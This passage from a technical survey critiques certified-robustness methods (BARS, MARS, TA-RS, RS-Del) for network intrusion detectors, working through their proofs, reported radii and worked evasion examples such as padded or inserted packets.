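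The function $\Phi$ turns a noise value into a percentile, and $F_i^{-1}$ returns the value at the same percentile of a new distribution. That new distribution is built from up to $K$ standard ones. Besides the Gaussian, Wang and colleagues offer three distributions with heavier tails, meaning that they produce extreme values more often. The one they use most is ISRU, with cumulative distribution function

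$$H(v) = \frac12 + \frac{v}{2\sqrt{1+v^2}}.$$

The search first finds the noise shape, which is the relative amount of noise in each feature. It fixes $t$ at 1, adds noise to the training flows and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights that set the shape, leaving the classifier unchanged, so that the noisy copies land near the decision boundary. For Kitsune and CADE, which raise an alert when an anomaly score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the loss on each noisy copy amounts to $|s - \tau|$. Minimising this loss moves copies towards the threshold from either side. ACID has several classes, so it uses a classification loss with the same effect.

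That loss alone leaves some features with poorly chosen noise, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty on small weights, $\lambda\sum\log(1+e^{-w})$. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, needs tuning. On one of the Kitsune datasets, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 0.001 increased the mean robustness radius from 0.369 to 0.421, but raising it further to 0.1 reduced the radius to 0.309.

The method then searches for the overall scale, starting at $t = 0$. It certifies the training flows at $t$ and at a slightly larger value, and moves in whichever direction increases the mean robustness radius. The steps become smaller each time the direction reverses.

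For datasets with several classes, BARS trains a separate transformer for each class. This is a problem on live traffic, where the operator doesn't know the class in advance. If the operator chooses the noise from the predicted class, an attacker may be able to change that choice, which would violate Theorem 1's assumption that the weights are the same at the original and the altered flow. There are sound ways to adapt the noise. Lyu and colleagues certify all the steps of an adaptive defence together, including those that depend on earlier noisy results. *ANCER* (2021) adapts the ellipsoid to each input and keeps a memory of earlier certificates so that regions with different labels don't overlap.

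### Measured radii

Wang and colleagues tested BARS with 10,000 noisy copies per input. The Kitsune data come from a network of household and office devices. One dataset contains an infection by Mirai, malware that takes over such devices, and another contains a flood of messages in SSDP, a device-discovery protocol. CADE and ACID used flows from IDS2018, a collection recorded on a large test network.

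The table gives the mean robustness radius in each case. "CROWN" is the best result from three verifiers in the CROWN family, none of which could handle ACID, whose network uses sine functions. The last two columns show two versions of BARS-G. The main version replaces the Gaussian function $\Phi$ with a sigmoid curve to save time, and the other computes $\Phi$ exactly.

| Classifier and traffic | CROWN | Plain smoothing | BARS-L | BARS-G | BARS-G, exact $\Phi$ |
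|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, Mirai dataset | 0.300 | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 | 0.164 |
| Kitsune, SSDP dataset | 0.563 | 0.782 | 1.031 | 1.306 | 0.476 |
| CADE, benign | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| CADE, Hulk web flood | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| CADE, infiltration | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.231 | 0.163 |
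| ACID, benign | – | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 | 0.230 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | – | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 | 0.069 |
| ACID, HOIC web flood | – | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.074 |
| ACID, botnet | – | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 | 0.205 |

On the Mirai dataset, α-CROWN reached 0.300 and β-CROWN 0.290, so both beat plain smoothing but not BARS. BARS-L improved on plain smoothing in every row, increasing the radius by 15% to 27% for ACID and by roughly 100% or more for CADE.

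BARS-G has the largest radii, but its lead depends on the approximation. With the exact Gaussian function, it falls below BARS-L in nine of the ten rows and below plain smoothing in six. Wang and colleagues present the approximation as both faster and tighter, but it also changes the noise that the classifier receives. Exact ISRU noise has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, which may be why it works so badly.

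The Kitsune figures cover only normal traffic, since BARS doesn't certify flows that the detector flags as anomalous. They measure how far normal traffic is from causing a false alarm, not how much an attacker would have to change Mirai traffic to hide it.

The comparison with CROWN could also be fairer. Wang and colleagues say that giving CROWN a separate limit for each feature would require testing an enormous number of combinations. That is true of a search over all possible limits, but an operator could avoid the search by using the weights BARS-L has already found. Dividing the features by those weights would let CROWN certify an ordinary ball, which would correspond to an ellipsoid of the same shape as BARS-L's.

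An ablation test, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, suggests that the scale search is the most important component. For BARS-G on the Mirai dataset, the scale search alone gave a mean radius of 0.196. Adding the transformer raised it to 0.267, and the full method, which also includes the shape search, gave 0.421. With the transformer and the shape search but no scale search, the radius was 0.035.

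### What the average radius hides

If two features have weights 1 and 9 and $r$ is 0.5, their dimension-wise radii are 0.5 and 4.5, and the average, $R$, is 2.5. A change of 1 in the first feature alone is smaller than $R$ but lies outside the region. The largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid has a radius of 0.5, a fifth of $R$.

In general, that ball's radius is the smallest weight times $r$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports this radius, which depends only on the feature with the least noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also separates the full certified region from the smaller ball inside it. Unlike an average, the ball's radius measures how little an attacker needs to change if the attacker can choose any feature.

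ANCER measures a region's size by its volume. In the example, the ellipse has the same area as a circle of radius 1.5, so the average overstates its size even by this standard. This happens whenever the weights differ, because volume depends on their geometric mean, which is smaller than their arithmetic mean.

An unimportant feature can distort the average much more. Suppose the classifier ignores a third feature, and the operator gives it a weight of 90. The extra noise changes no votes, and the classifier is no harder to fool through the first two features, but $R$ rises from 2.5 to 16.7. The BARS search chooses the scale that maximises the average and penalises small weights, so it favours this kind of increase. Volume has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

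For HOIC floods, BARS-G raised ACID's mean radius from 0.141 under plain smoothing to 0.186. But the two smallest feature radii that Wang and colleagues list for BARS-G are 0.052, for the number of bytes sent in the initial window, and 0.094, for the longest gap between outgoing packets. Plain smoothing allows any single feature, including these two, to change by 0.141 on average, so BARS-G's stated limit is 63% lower for an attacker who targets the initial window. The sender can influence both features, so such attacks are plausible.

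In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the number of autoencoders in Kitsune while holding its detection score almost constant. The mean robustness radius was 4.55 with two autoencoders and 0.46 with 32. The standard deviation of the radii across features was 25% of the mean with two autoencoders and about 80% with 32. An operator choosing between the versions would learn more from the radii of the features that attackers can alter than from the mean radius.

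### Where Theorem 2 fails

The problem with BARS-G is more serious than a misleading average. Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to the general transformer and gives the region

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\Psi_i^{-1}(\delta_i)\big)^2} < r,$$

with dimension-wise radii $\Psi_i(r)$. For a linear transformer this is the ellipsoid of Theorem 1. For any other transformer, the proof establishes something about a classifier that the operator doesn't run.

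The proof applies the Gaussian certificate to $z$, the noise before the transformation. Shifting $z_i$ by $\Psi_i^{-1}(\delta_i)$ does produce a noisy copy of a flow near $x+\delta$. But to describe that copy as "the altered flow plus noise", the theorem has to define the noise as

$$\varepsilon'_i = \Psi_i\big(\Psi_i^{-1}(\delta_i) + z_i\big) - \delta_i.$$

This is equation 15 in the BARS paper, and its right-hand side contains $\delta_i$. When an altered flow arrives, the operator doesn't know what the attacker changed and adds $\Psi_i(z_i)$. The two kinds of noise are identical for every $\delta$ only if $\Psi_i(u+z) = \Psi_i(u) + \Psi_i(z)$ for all $u$ and $z$. Among increasing functions, only linear ones satisfy this. With $\Psi_i(z) = w_i z$, the $\delta_i$ cancels and leaves $w_i z_i$, which is the noise the operator adds.

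An example with one feature shows that the difference can change the label. Suppose the original flow has the value 0 and the operator adds exact ISRU noise with a weight of 1. The base classifier labels a flow "benign" when the value lies between 3.4 and 4.6 and "attack" everywhere else. It labels 99.1% of noisy copies of the original flow "attack", which makes $r$ about 2.37. Theorem 2 converts this into a certified radius of 5.2. The intruder then raises the feature by 4, which is within that radius.

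| Flow and noise | Copies labelled "benign" | Smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| Original flow, operator's noise | 0.9% | Attack |
| Altered flow, noise assumed by Theorem 2 | 9% | Attack |
| Altered flow, operator's noise | 51% | Benign |

The theorem assumes much wider noise around the altered flow, so most copies would miss the narrow "benign" interval. The operator's noise is concentrated near zero, so just over half of the copies fall inside that interval. The smoothed classifier therefore changes its label at a distance of 4, even though its certificate covers distances up to 5.2.

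Theorem 2 gives exactly the correct radius for some classifiers, such as a base classifier with one feature and a single threshold. But randomised smoothing is supposed to work without knowledge of the base classifier's shape, and neural networks can have isolated regions like the one in the example.

All ten of the main BARS-G configurations use ISRU noise, alone or in a mixture, so none is linear. The sigmoid approximation doesn't make them linear either, because it turns the ISRU transformer into a multiple of a hyperbolic sine. The BARS-G radii in the table are therefore not proven guarantees. Theorem 1 is unaffected, and BARS-L provides valid certificates as long as its weights are fixed in advance.

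No published correction or reply appears to exist. Huang (2025), in *Research on Key Techniques for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, criticises the BARS guarantee as relatively loose, meaning its radii are smaller than they could be, but doesn't dispute Theorem 2.

A similar obstacle arises with images. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) sought to certify classifiers against rotation. Because of rounding and interpolation, rotating a digital image twice doesn't give quite the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. The usual smoothing argument therefore doesn't apply directly to the rotated image, and they had to develop separate defences with different kinds of guarantee.

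An operator can soundly use non-Gaussian noise on flow statistics in at least two ways. One is to start from a certificate proved for that noise distribution and then rescale the features, as *Universal Asymmetric Randomization* does for several distributions. The other is to transform the features before adding Gaussian noise. For example, an operator could add noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ to the logarithm of a flow's duration. If 99% of the noisy copies got the same label, the certificate would cover any duration up to 1.79 times the original, or about 3.5 seconds for the password guesser's flow. The proof holds because the noise depends on the flow that arrives and not on an unknown change to it.

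### How MARS enlarges the region

*MARS* (multi-order adaptive randomized smoothing; Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two-stage noise search from BARS and supplements the share of votes $p_A$ ("zero-order" information) with its gradient ("first-order" information). The gradient measures how quickly $p_A$ changes as the flow's features change.

The gradient helps because the standard radius assumes the worst possible base classifier, whose boundary is straight and perpendicular to the attack. For that classifier, the vote falls as steeply as possible, with a gradient of $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If the actual gradient is smaller, the base classifier can't be this worst case, so the certified radius can increase.

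The new worst case is a classifier that says "attack" only in a slab between two parallel boundaries. Let $z_2 < z_1$ be the positions of those boundaries along the direction of the attack, in units of $\sigma$. They have to match the observed vote and gradient, and the radius $R$ is the distance at which the vote falls to one half:

$$\Phi(z_1)-\Phi(z_2)=p_A, \qquad \phi(z_1)-\phi(z_2)=\sigma\|\nabla p_A(x)\|_2,$$

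$$\Phi\!\left(z_1-\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(z_2-\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right)=\tfrac12.$$

The gain is greatest when the gradient is zero. The slab is then symmetrical, and for $p_A = 0.9$ the radius grows from 1.28$\sigma$ to 1.64$\sigma$, an increase of 28%. This maximum gain shrinks as the vote becomes more decisive, to 11% when $p_A$ is 0.99 and 6% when all 10,000 copies agree (with $\alpha = 0.001$). First-order information can therefore make a large relative difference only for flows whose radii were already small.

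Huang's published procedure puts a confidence bound on $p_A$ but uses only a point estimate of the gradient. If that estimate is too low, the radius is too large, so a valid certificate would also need an upper bound on the gradient.

### Sensitivity weights without a proof

Once MARS has an overall radius $R$, it divides the radius among the features according to how much each one affects the classifier's score. It calculates the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, averages it over the training flows of a class to get $\bar s_i$, and sets

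$$\tilde s_i = \frac{e^{\bar s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} e^{\bar s_j}}, \qquad R_i = \frac{R}{d\,\tilde s_i}.$$

A feature with a low sensitivity $\tilde s_i$ thus gets a large radius. In BARS-L, the dimension-wise radii follow from the noise the operator added. MARS instead computes them afterwards with a formula, and Huang gives no proof that the resulting limits hold.

The radii for individual features can be wrong in a simple case. Suppose two features have average derivatives of 2 and 0, and $R$ is 1. The formula gives them radii of 0.57 and 4.2. But a derivative of zero only means that small changes to the second feature had no effect on the training flows. If the smoothed label changes once that feature has risen by 1.1, the radius of 4.2 is wrong.

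The formula also uses the sign of the derivative. If two features have average derivatives of −2 and 0, the first, which strongly affects the score, gets a radius of 4.2, and the second, which has no measured effect, gets 0.57. Taking absolute values would remove this reversal but would still not provide a proof.

For GoldenEye, a denial-of-service attack on web servers, Huang reports an overall mean radius of 2.23 for ACID. The individual radii range from 0.043, for the variability of the gaps in a flow, to 11.4, for the size of the smallest outgoing packet. The features are scaled from 0 to 1, so a radius of 11.4 would mean that the smallest packet size could take any value in that range without changing the label. The high radii are not safe limits, but the low ones may still help an operator identify sensitive features, such as packet timing.

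### The reported gains over BARS

Huang and colleagues report that MARS increased the mean certified radius by an average of 12.23% compared with BARS. That average covers nine combinations of classifier and traffic class, and excludes a tenth in which neither method certified anything. Six of the nine gains are below 2%. The largest, 93.66%, was for SSH password guessing in one CADE dataset, where the radius rose from about 0.245 to 0.474. Without it, the average gain would be about 2%. This pattern is consistent with the mathematics, since close votes leave the most room for improvement.

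MARS also gives radii for two other distances, the sum of all the changes ($\ell_1$) and the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$). With Gaussian noise, its $\ell_\infty$ radii are about a ninth of the Euclidean ones. A Euclidean ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions contains a cube that extends $R/\sqrt{d}$ in each direction, so geometry alone would give nearly the same ratio for about 83 features. Replacing Gaussian noise with Laplacian noise, which has a sharper peak, raised the $\ell_1$ radius for CADE's Hulk floods from 1.64 to about 3.35, but reduced it for SSH password guessing from about 0.50 to 0.01.

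Huang's absolute figures differ from those in the BARS paper, although both papers certify ACID on the same four classes of IDS2018, with the same number of training flows in each. For benign traffic, Wang and colleagues report a mean radius of 0.312 for plain smoothing and 0.484 for BARS-G. Huang reports 0.001 for plain smoothing and 1.86 for BARS. Wang and colleagues tuned the noise for plain smoothing with their own search, and a difference in tuning could explain why plain smoothing did so much worse in Huang's tests. The size of MARS's advantage remains uncertain until someone runs both methods with the same noise settings and reports the smallest radius as well as the average.

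## Certifying only the features an attacker controls

Plain smoothing, BARS and MARS add noise to every flow statistic, including those an intruder can't alter. The password guesser doesn't choose how many bytes the company's server sends back, yet noise on that feature can still make the classifier's votes disagree. An operator could instead add noise only to the features the intruder controls and prove that no small change to them alters the label. The operator would need a list of those features, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it.

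### Which features an attacker controls

Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorts flow features into three groups:

- Directly controllable features depend only on the attacker's machine. Examples are the number of packets it sends, their total bytes and the TCP flags it sets, which are single bits in a packet's header.
- Indirectly controllable features are aggregates that the attacker influences but doesn't set, such as the flow's overall rate.
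- Uncontrollable features depend on the other machine, the network or the monitoring system, such as the size of the server's replies.

Timing is the borderline case because the intruder decides when to send each packet, but many gaps in the flow end with a reply from the server. Li puts the gaps between all packets in the indirect group and says the right group for duration depends on the setting.

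Other papers differ on which features the attacker can change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) lets the attacker change 42 features, including duration and flow-wide rates, but not TCP flags. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker change five totals freely, and eight other features are recalculated from them.

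| Feature | Li | Zaro | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing packets and bytes | Direct | Controllable | Free |
| Incoming packets and bytes | Uncontrollable | Fixed | Free |
| Flow duration | Borderline | Controllable | Free |
| Gaps between all packets | Indirect | Controllable | Fixed |
| Flow bytes per second | Indirect | Controllable | Recalculated |
| TCP flags set by the sender | Direct | Fixed | Fixed |

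An attacker also can't change some features without ruining the attack. If the attacker is guessing passwords, for example, changing the destination address would send the guesses to the wrong machine. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) therefore treats the destination address as a feature the attacker can't change, and grades features as low, medium or high in "perturb-ability".

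### Adding noise to one group

Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing (TA-RS), which the same author published in July 2026, adds Gaussian noise only to the directly controllable features. Let $D$ be the set of those features. If the winning label's probability $p_A$ exceeds $\tfrac12$, the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change $\delta$ with

$$\delta_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin D, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

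The proof treats the features outside $D$ as constants, so the base classifier depends only on the features in $D$, and the standard argument from Cohen and colleagues applies to those. In BARS terms, every feature outside $D$ has a noise weight of zero, so the ellipsoid has no width in those directions.

The base classifiers are two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, each with about eight billion parameters. A template converts each noisy copy's features to text, and the model outputs a label such as "Normal" or "DoS" (denial of service). The conversion to text counts as part of the base classifier, so it doesn't affect the proof.

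The experiments used CIC-IDS-2018 (the IDS2018 collection from the BARS tests), HIKARI-2021 (which contains encrypted traffic), and RT-IoT2022 (traffic from internet-connected devices). Each test set had up to 40 flows per class, for a total of 120 to 168 flows. Each certificate used $N = 200$ noisy copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, and the main results are for $\sigma = 0.25$.

### Which ingredient did the work

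TA-RS restricts the noise to controllable features and fine-tunes the language model on noisy flows. The default procedure adds two noisy copies of every training flow, and a variant adds four.

The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05. "Isotropic" means equal noise on every feature in both fine-tuning and certification, which makes it the fairest baseline.

| Dataset and model | TA-RS, no noisy fine-tuning | TA-RS, two copies | Isotropic, two copies | TA-RS, four copies | Isotropic, four copies |
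|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 21% | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14% | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 33% | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 57% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | – | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | – | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

Noisy fine-tuning raised certified accuracy on the first two datasets from 14–57% to 68–100%. Without it, three of the four combinations did no better than guessing. Li suggests that a small numerical change may strongly affect a language model because it can alter several of the text fragments, or tokens, the model reads.

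Much of the advantage of TA-RS in the paper's most striking comparison came from how the model was fine-tuned. On CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 abstained on 68% of flows with isotropic noise and 8% with TA-RS, and certified accuracy rose from 4% to 76%. The model had been fine-tuned with noise on the controllable features alone, so isotropic smoothing added noise to features that had always been clean in training, and the votes split. With a model fine-tuned on isotropic noise, the advantage of TA-RS fell from 72 points to 19. For Qwen3 it was 4 points, which could easily be chance with 160 test flows and a single fine-tuning run.

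Averaged over all six rows, isotropic smoothing scores 74% and TA-RS 57% with two noisy copies. With four copies, TA-RS scores 78% and isotropic smoothing 70%. When their scores are equal, isotropic smoothing gives the stronger guarantee, because its certificate covers changes of the same size to any feature.

Another experiment isolates the effect of feature choice. The models fine-tuned on isotropic noise were certified with noise added either to the controllable features or to a random set of the same size. Certified accuracy averaged 70% for the controllable features and 72% for the random ones, so fine-tuning on noise accounts for most of the certified accuracy. Choosing the controllable features makes the certificate relevant to an attack but doesn't reliably make certification easier.

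On RT-IoT2022, the features an attacker controls were the hardest to certify. With two noisy copies in fine-tuning, certified accuracy was 70% for LLaMA3 and 57% for Qwen3 when the noise was on 27 randomly chosen features, compared with 4% and 10% when it was on the 27 controllable ones. Using four copies raised the figures to 76% and 69% but reduced LLaMA3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%, so an operator would have to tune the number of copies for each network.

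### From a budget per feature to a radius

Li rescales features to run from 0 to 1 and limits the attacker to changing each controllable feature by at most 0.05. That is 5% of a feature's range in the training data, or several thousand bytes for a byte count that ranges up to about 100,000. The TA-RS certificate instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. As with the ellipsoid, changing all $k$ controllable features by the full 0.05 multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{k}$, so the certified radius must exceed $0.05\sqrt{k}$ to cover every allowed change.

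| Dataset | Direct / indirect / uncontrollable features | Radius needed | Certified accuracy, LLaMA3 | Certified accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 / 7 / 4 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 / 32 / 25 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022, four copies | 27 / 32 / 24 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

These figures are more informative about security than the ones for a radius of 0.05, which allows each of 14 features to change by only 0.013 when spread equally. Using 200 copies caps the radius at 0.46 for $\sigma = 0.25$, and larger budgets soon need a radius above that cap. A budget of 0.15 per feature, which Li also tests, would need a radius of at least 0.56 on all three datasets.

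The conversion also assumes that both papers scale their features the same way, which is doubtful. The TA-RS paper says that it standardised features, dividing each by its standard deviation, but its discussion of flags assumes a range from 0 to 1. If it did standardise them, a change of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation. For a byte count whose standard deviation is 2% of its range, Li's budget would allow a change of 2.5 standard deviations, fifty times as much. The last two columns of the table would then not describe Li's budget.

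A verifier that works directly with a limit for each feature avoids the factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Zaro did this for two decision-tree models, a random forest and XGBoost, using an exact search for any altered flow that would escape detection. The search kept packet counts as whole numbers and every average between its minimum and maximum. With a budget that lets a typical feature grow by a factor of about 1.9, it certified at least 99.8% of attack flows for the random forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. These high rates may be partly due to features that Zaro holds fixed, such as flags and server replies. Zaro considers this plausible but didn't test it. If so, the result depends on the attacker being unable to control flags, and Li takes the opposite view.

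### A padded packet and a flipped flag

Suppose again that the password guesser adds 100 bytes to each of the 60 outgoing packets. Outgoing bytes rise from 30,000 to 36,000, and the mean outgoing packet size from 500 to 600 bytes. If the ranges are 100,000 bytes for the total and 1,460 for the mean, the scaled changes are 0.060 and 0.068. Their combined length is 0.09, well within the radius of a typical certified flow.

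But padding also changes statistics for the flow as a whole. The formulas that Zhang and colleagues list for CIC-IDS-2018 include

$$\text{bytes per second} = \frac{\text{outgoing bytes} + \text{incoming bytes}}{\text{duration}}, \qquad \text{average packet size} = \frac{\text{outgoing bytes} + \text{incoming bytes}}{\text{number of packets}}.$$

The flow's rate therefore rises from about 19,200 to 22,200 bytes per second, and its average packet size from 380 to 440 bytes. Li classes flow-wide aggregates like these as only indirectly controllable, so the TA-RS theorem holds only if they stay exactly the same. If the classifier uses either one, the padded flow lies outside the certified region.

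The paper states this restriction and argues that a broader certificate would cover changes the attacker can't make. That justifies leaving out the server's replies, but not rates and averages, which the attacker changes by padding a packet, even unintentionally. Li's companion paper acknowledges that its attacks don't enforce the relationships between features.

One of the paper's own experiments suggests a partial remedy. It added a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to the features outside the controllable group, and certified accuracy changed by at most two points. The paper kept the narrower TA-RS certificate, but the ellipsoid theorem from BARS would give this noise a region with some width in every direction. In the example, the average packet size and its standard deviation move by a combined 0.053 in scaled units. The padded flow would then be at a distance of

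$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.091}{0.25}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.053}{0.05}\right)^2} \approx 1.12,$$

which a certificate covers if the lower bound on $p_A$ is above 87%. The change in the byte rate adds almost nothing if rates range up to a million bytes per second.

Alternatively, the operator could add noise to the basic totals and recalculate the rates and averages before writing the text. The recalculation would become part of the base classifier, so the certificate would automatically cover the effect of changed totals on those features. This works only for features that can be calculated exactly from the totals, which excludes standard deviations.

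A TCP flag can only be 0 or 1, so flipping it moves the feature by 1 if features are scaled from 0 to 1. The median certified radii at $\sigma = 0.25$ are at most 0.46, which is too small to cover a flip. At $\sigma = 1$, the median is 0.96 for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, still just too small, and 1.83 for Qwen3 on HIKARI-2021, which would be enough. If the features were standardised instead, even 1.83 would be too small, because a binary feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 and a flip would therefore move it by at least 2.

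The TA-RS paper calls its certificate conservative for flags, since no attacker within the certified radius can flip one. That is true, but an attacker need not stay within that radius. If the attacker can set the flag, as Li's grouping assumes, the certificate doesn't cover that attack. The paper says a fully rigorous treatment would use discrete noise. In the simplest version, the operator would replace the flag with a random 0 or 1 in every copy. The attacker's choice would then have no effect, but the classifier would lose whatever information the flag carried.

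The paper's other replies are more convincing. It clips noisy values to limits fixed by the protocol, which is as safe here as it was for packet sizes. Packet counts must be whole numbers, but a certificate for every value in a region also covers the whole numbers in it, so ignoring this restriction can only make the proof stricter than necessary. The restriction does matter for attacks, because some succeed only with fractional values. On an older dataset, Li found that rounding reduced attack success by 3.6% at a budget of 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 or more.

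### Feature vectors and real packets

TA-RS's guarantee is about feature vectors, but an intruder sends packets. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) illustrates the difference with a flow's duration. The duration is one number in the feature vector, but an attacker can edit it directly only by controlling the detector's own software. Otherwise, the attacker has to increase the flow's actual duration by changing the malware so that it waits between messages.

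Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this relationship formally, using Android malware as their main example. Let $z$ be the original packets and $\varphi$ the software that turns packets into features, so that $x = \varphi(z)$. If the attacker wants to change the features by $\delta$ and applies a real change $T$ to the packets, the result is

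$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. In the padding example, $\delta$ is the change in outgoing bytes and $\eta$ includes the change in the flow's rate.

A certificate protects against a packet-level change if the complete vector $x + \delta + \eta$ lies in the certified region. TA-RS covers small values of $\delta$ but requires $\eta$ to be zero outside the controllable group. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a corresponding attack on the feature vector exists, but their theorem applies only when the permitted feature changes include everything that real modifications produce. A rule that freezes the indirect features violates this condition, so the theorem cannot extend a feature-level proof under that rule to real attacks.

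A certified region also contains many vectors that no packets could produce. Covering them doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can make certification harder than necessary. Zaro checked altered flows against eight formulas like the two above and found that, on average, between 74% and 93% violated them. Recalculating the affected features after every step didn't significantly change how many attacks the models detected. An operator therefore can't assume that an attack is harmless just because its published feature vectors are impossible.

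Protecting a detector against impossible feature vectors sometimes also protects it against feasible ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) trained botnet detectors on altered flows that all broke the constraints on real traffic, then attacked the detectors with *FENCE* (2019), which updates related features together. The training raised detection under this attack to 100% on all three botnet datasets, including one where it had been 0%. The training alterations and FENCE changed the flows in nearly the same direction, which may explain the success. The same approach protected text classifiers much less, so the botnet result is encouraging evidence but does not replace a proof.

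Distance between feature vectors is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Suppose the password guesser sends one extra 1,460-byte dummy packet. The total number of bytes hardly changes, but the maximum outgoing packet size rises from 500 bytes to 1,460, which moves that feature by 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, no TA-RS certificate can cover a change that large.

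## Guarantees against inserted packets

One dummy packet causes even more trouble for a model that takes the packet sequence itself as input. Suppose the operator describes the password guesser's flow by its 100 packet sizes, each divided by 1,460, and the intruder sends a 500-byte dummy after the third packet. The sequence now has 101 entries, so it has no Euclidean distance from the original unless the operator cuts it back to 100. Because every later packet has moved back one place, the sizes then differ by 300 bytes at 39 positions, and the distance is

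$$\sqrt{39}\times\frac{300}{1460}\approx 1.28.$$

The intruder's dummy packet adds 500 bytes and moves the flow more than twice as far as padding every outgoing packet by 100 bytes, which adds 6,000 bytes in total. To certify a distance of 1.28 with Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.25$, the operator would need about 48 million noisy copies of the flow, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

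### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Inserting one dummy packet therefore produces a flow at edit distance 1 from the original, wherever the intruder puts the packet.

The number of edits depends on what the operator treats as one element. A 500-byte dummy packet counts as 500 insertions in a sequence of bytes but one in a sequence of packets. If each entry stores the gap since the previous packet, a dummy also shortens the gap before the next real packet, which adds a substitution. Storing arrival times avoids this, but then a single delay changes every later entry.

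### Smoothing by random deletion

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) proved the first edit-distance certificates for sequence classifiers in *RS-Del*. Their method deletes each element from each copy of a sequence independently with probability $p$, instead of adding noise. The base classifier labels the remaining elements in their original order, and the vote works as before. They train the base classifier on sequences shortened in the same way.

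They applied RS-Del to malware detection, using as the base classifier MalConv, a neural network that takes the raw bytes of a Windows program as input. With $p = 0.995$, smoothing reduced clean accuracy on their main dataset from 98.9% to 96.5%, and certified accuracy was 91% at a distance of 128 bytes. For comparison, they ran a set of detection rules used in industry and found that 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes each. On a second dataset, smoothing reduced accuracy more, from 98.9% to 86.9% at $p = 0.99$. Yan and colleagues later used RS-Del as a baseline for traffic classifiers.

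### The bound for inserted packets

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier labels a shortened copy of the original flow "attack", and suppose the intruder inserts $k$ packets. A copy of the altered flow loses all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. The operator decides about each packet independently, so in that case the rest of the copy has exactly the same distribution as a copy of the original. Even if every other copy gets the wrong label,

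$$\mathbb{P}(\text{attack}\mid\text{altered flow}) \ge p^k\,p_A.$$

The smoothed label stays the same if this exceeds one half, which means

$$k < \frac{\ln(2p_A)}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the limit is 6.48, so the certificate covers six insertions. With $p = 0.5$ it covers none, because a single inserted packet survives in half of the copies and $0.5 \times 0.99$ is less than 0.5.

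The result matches the published formula, $\lfloor \log(\nu/\mu)/\log p \rfloor$, where $\mu$ is $p_A$ and $\nu$ is the threshold of one half. The formula is in the row for deletions because Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the altered sequence back into the original, so an inserted packet counts as a deletion. An operator who used the row for insertions would get 37 instead of 6.

The worst case is realistic if the dummy looks unlike any real packet in the flow. If a base classifier outputs "benign" whenever such a dummy survives, it outputs "attack" with probability exactly $p^k p_A$.

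Even with a perfect base classifier ($p_A = 1$), $k$ cannot exceed $\ln 2/\ln(1/p)$. The same limit applies to any mixture of edits. The table compares this limit with the median radii from the main malware dataset.

| Deletion probability $p$ | Highest possible radius | Median radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 0.97 | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
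| 0.99 | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
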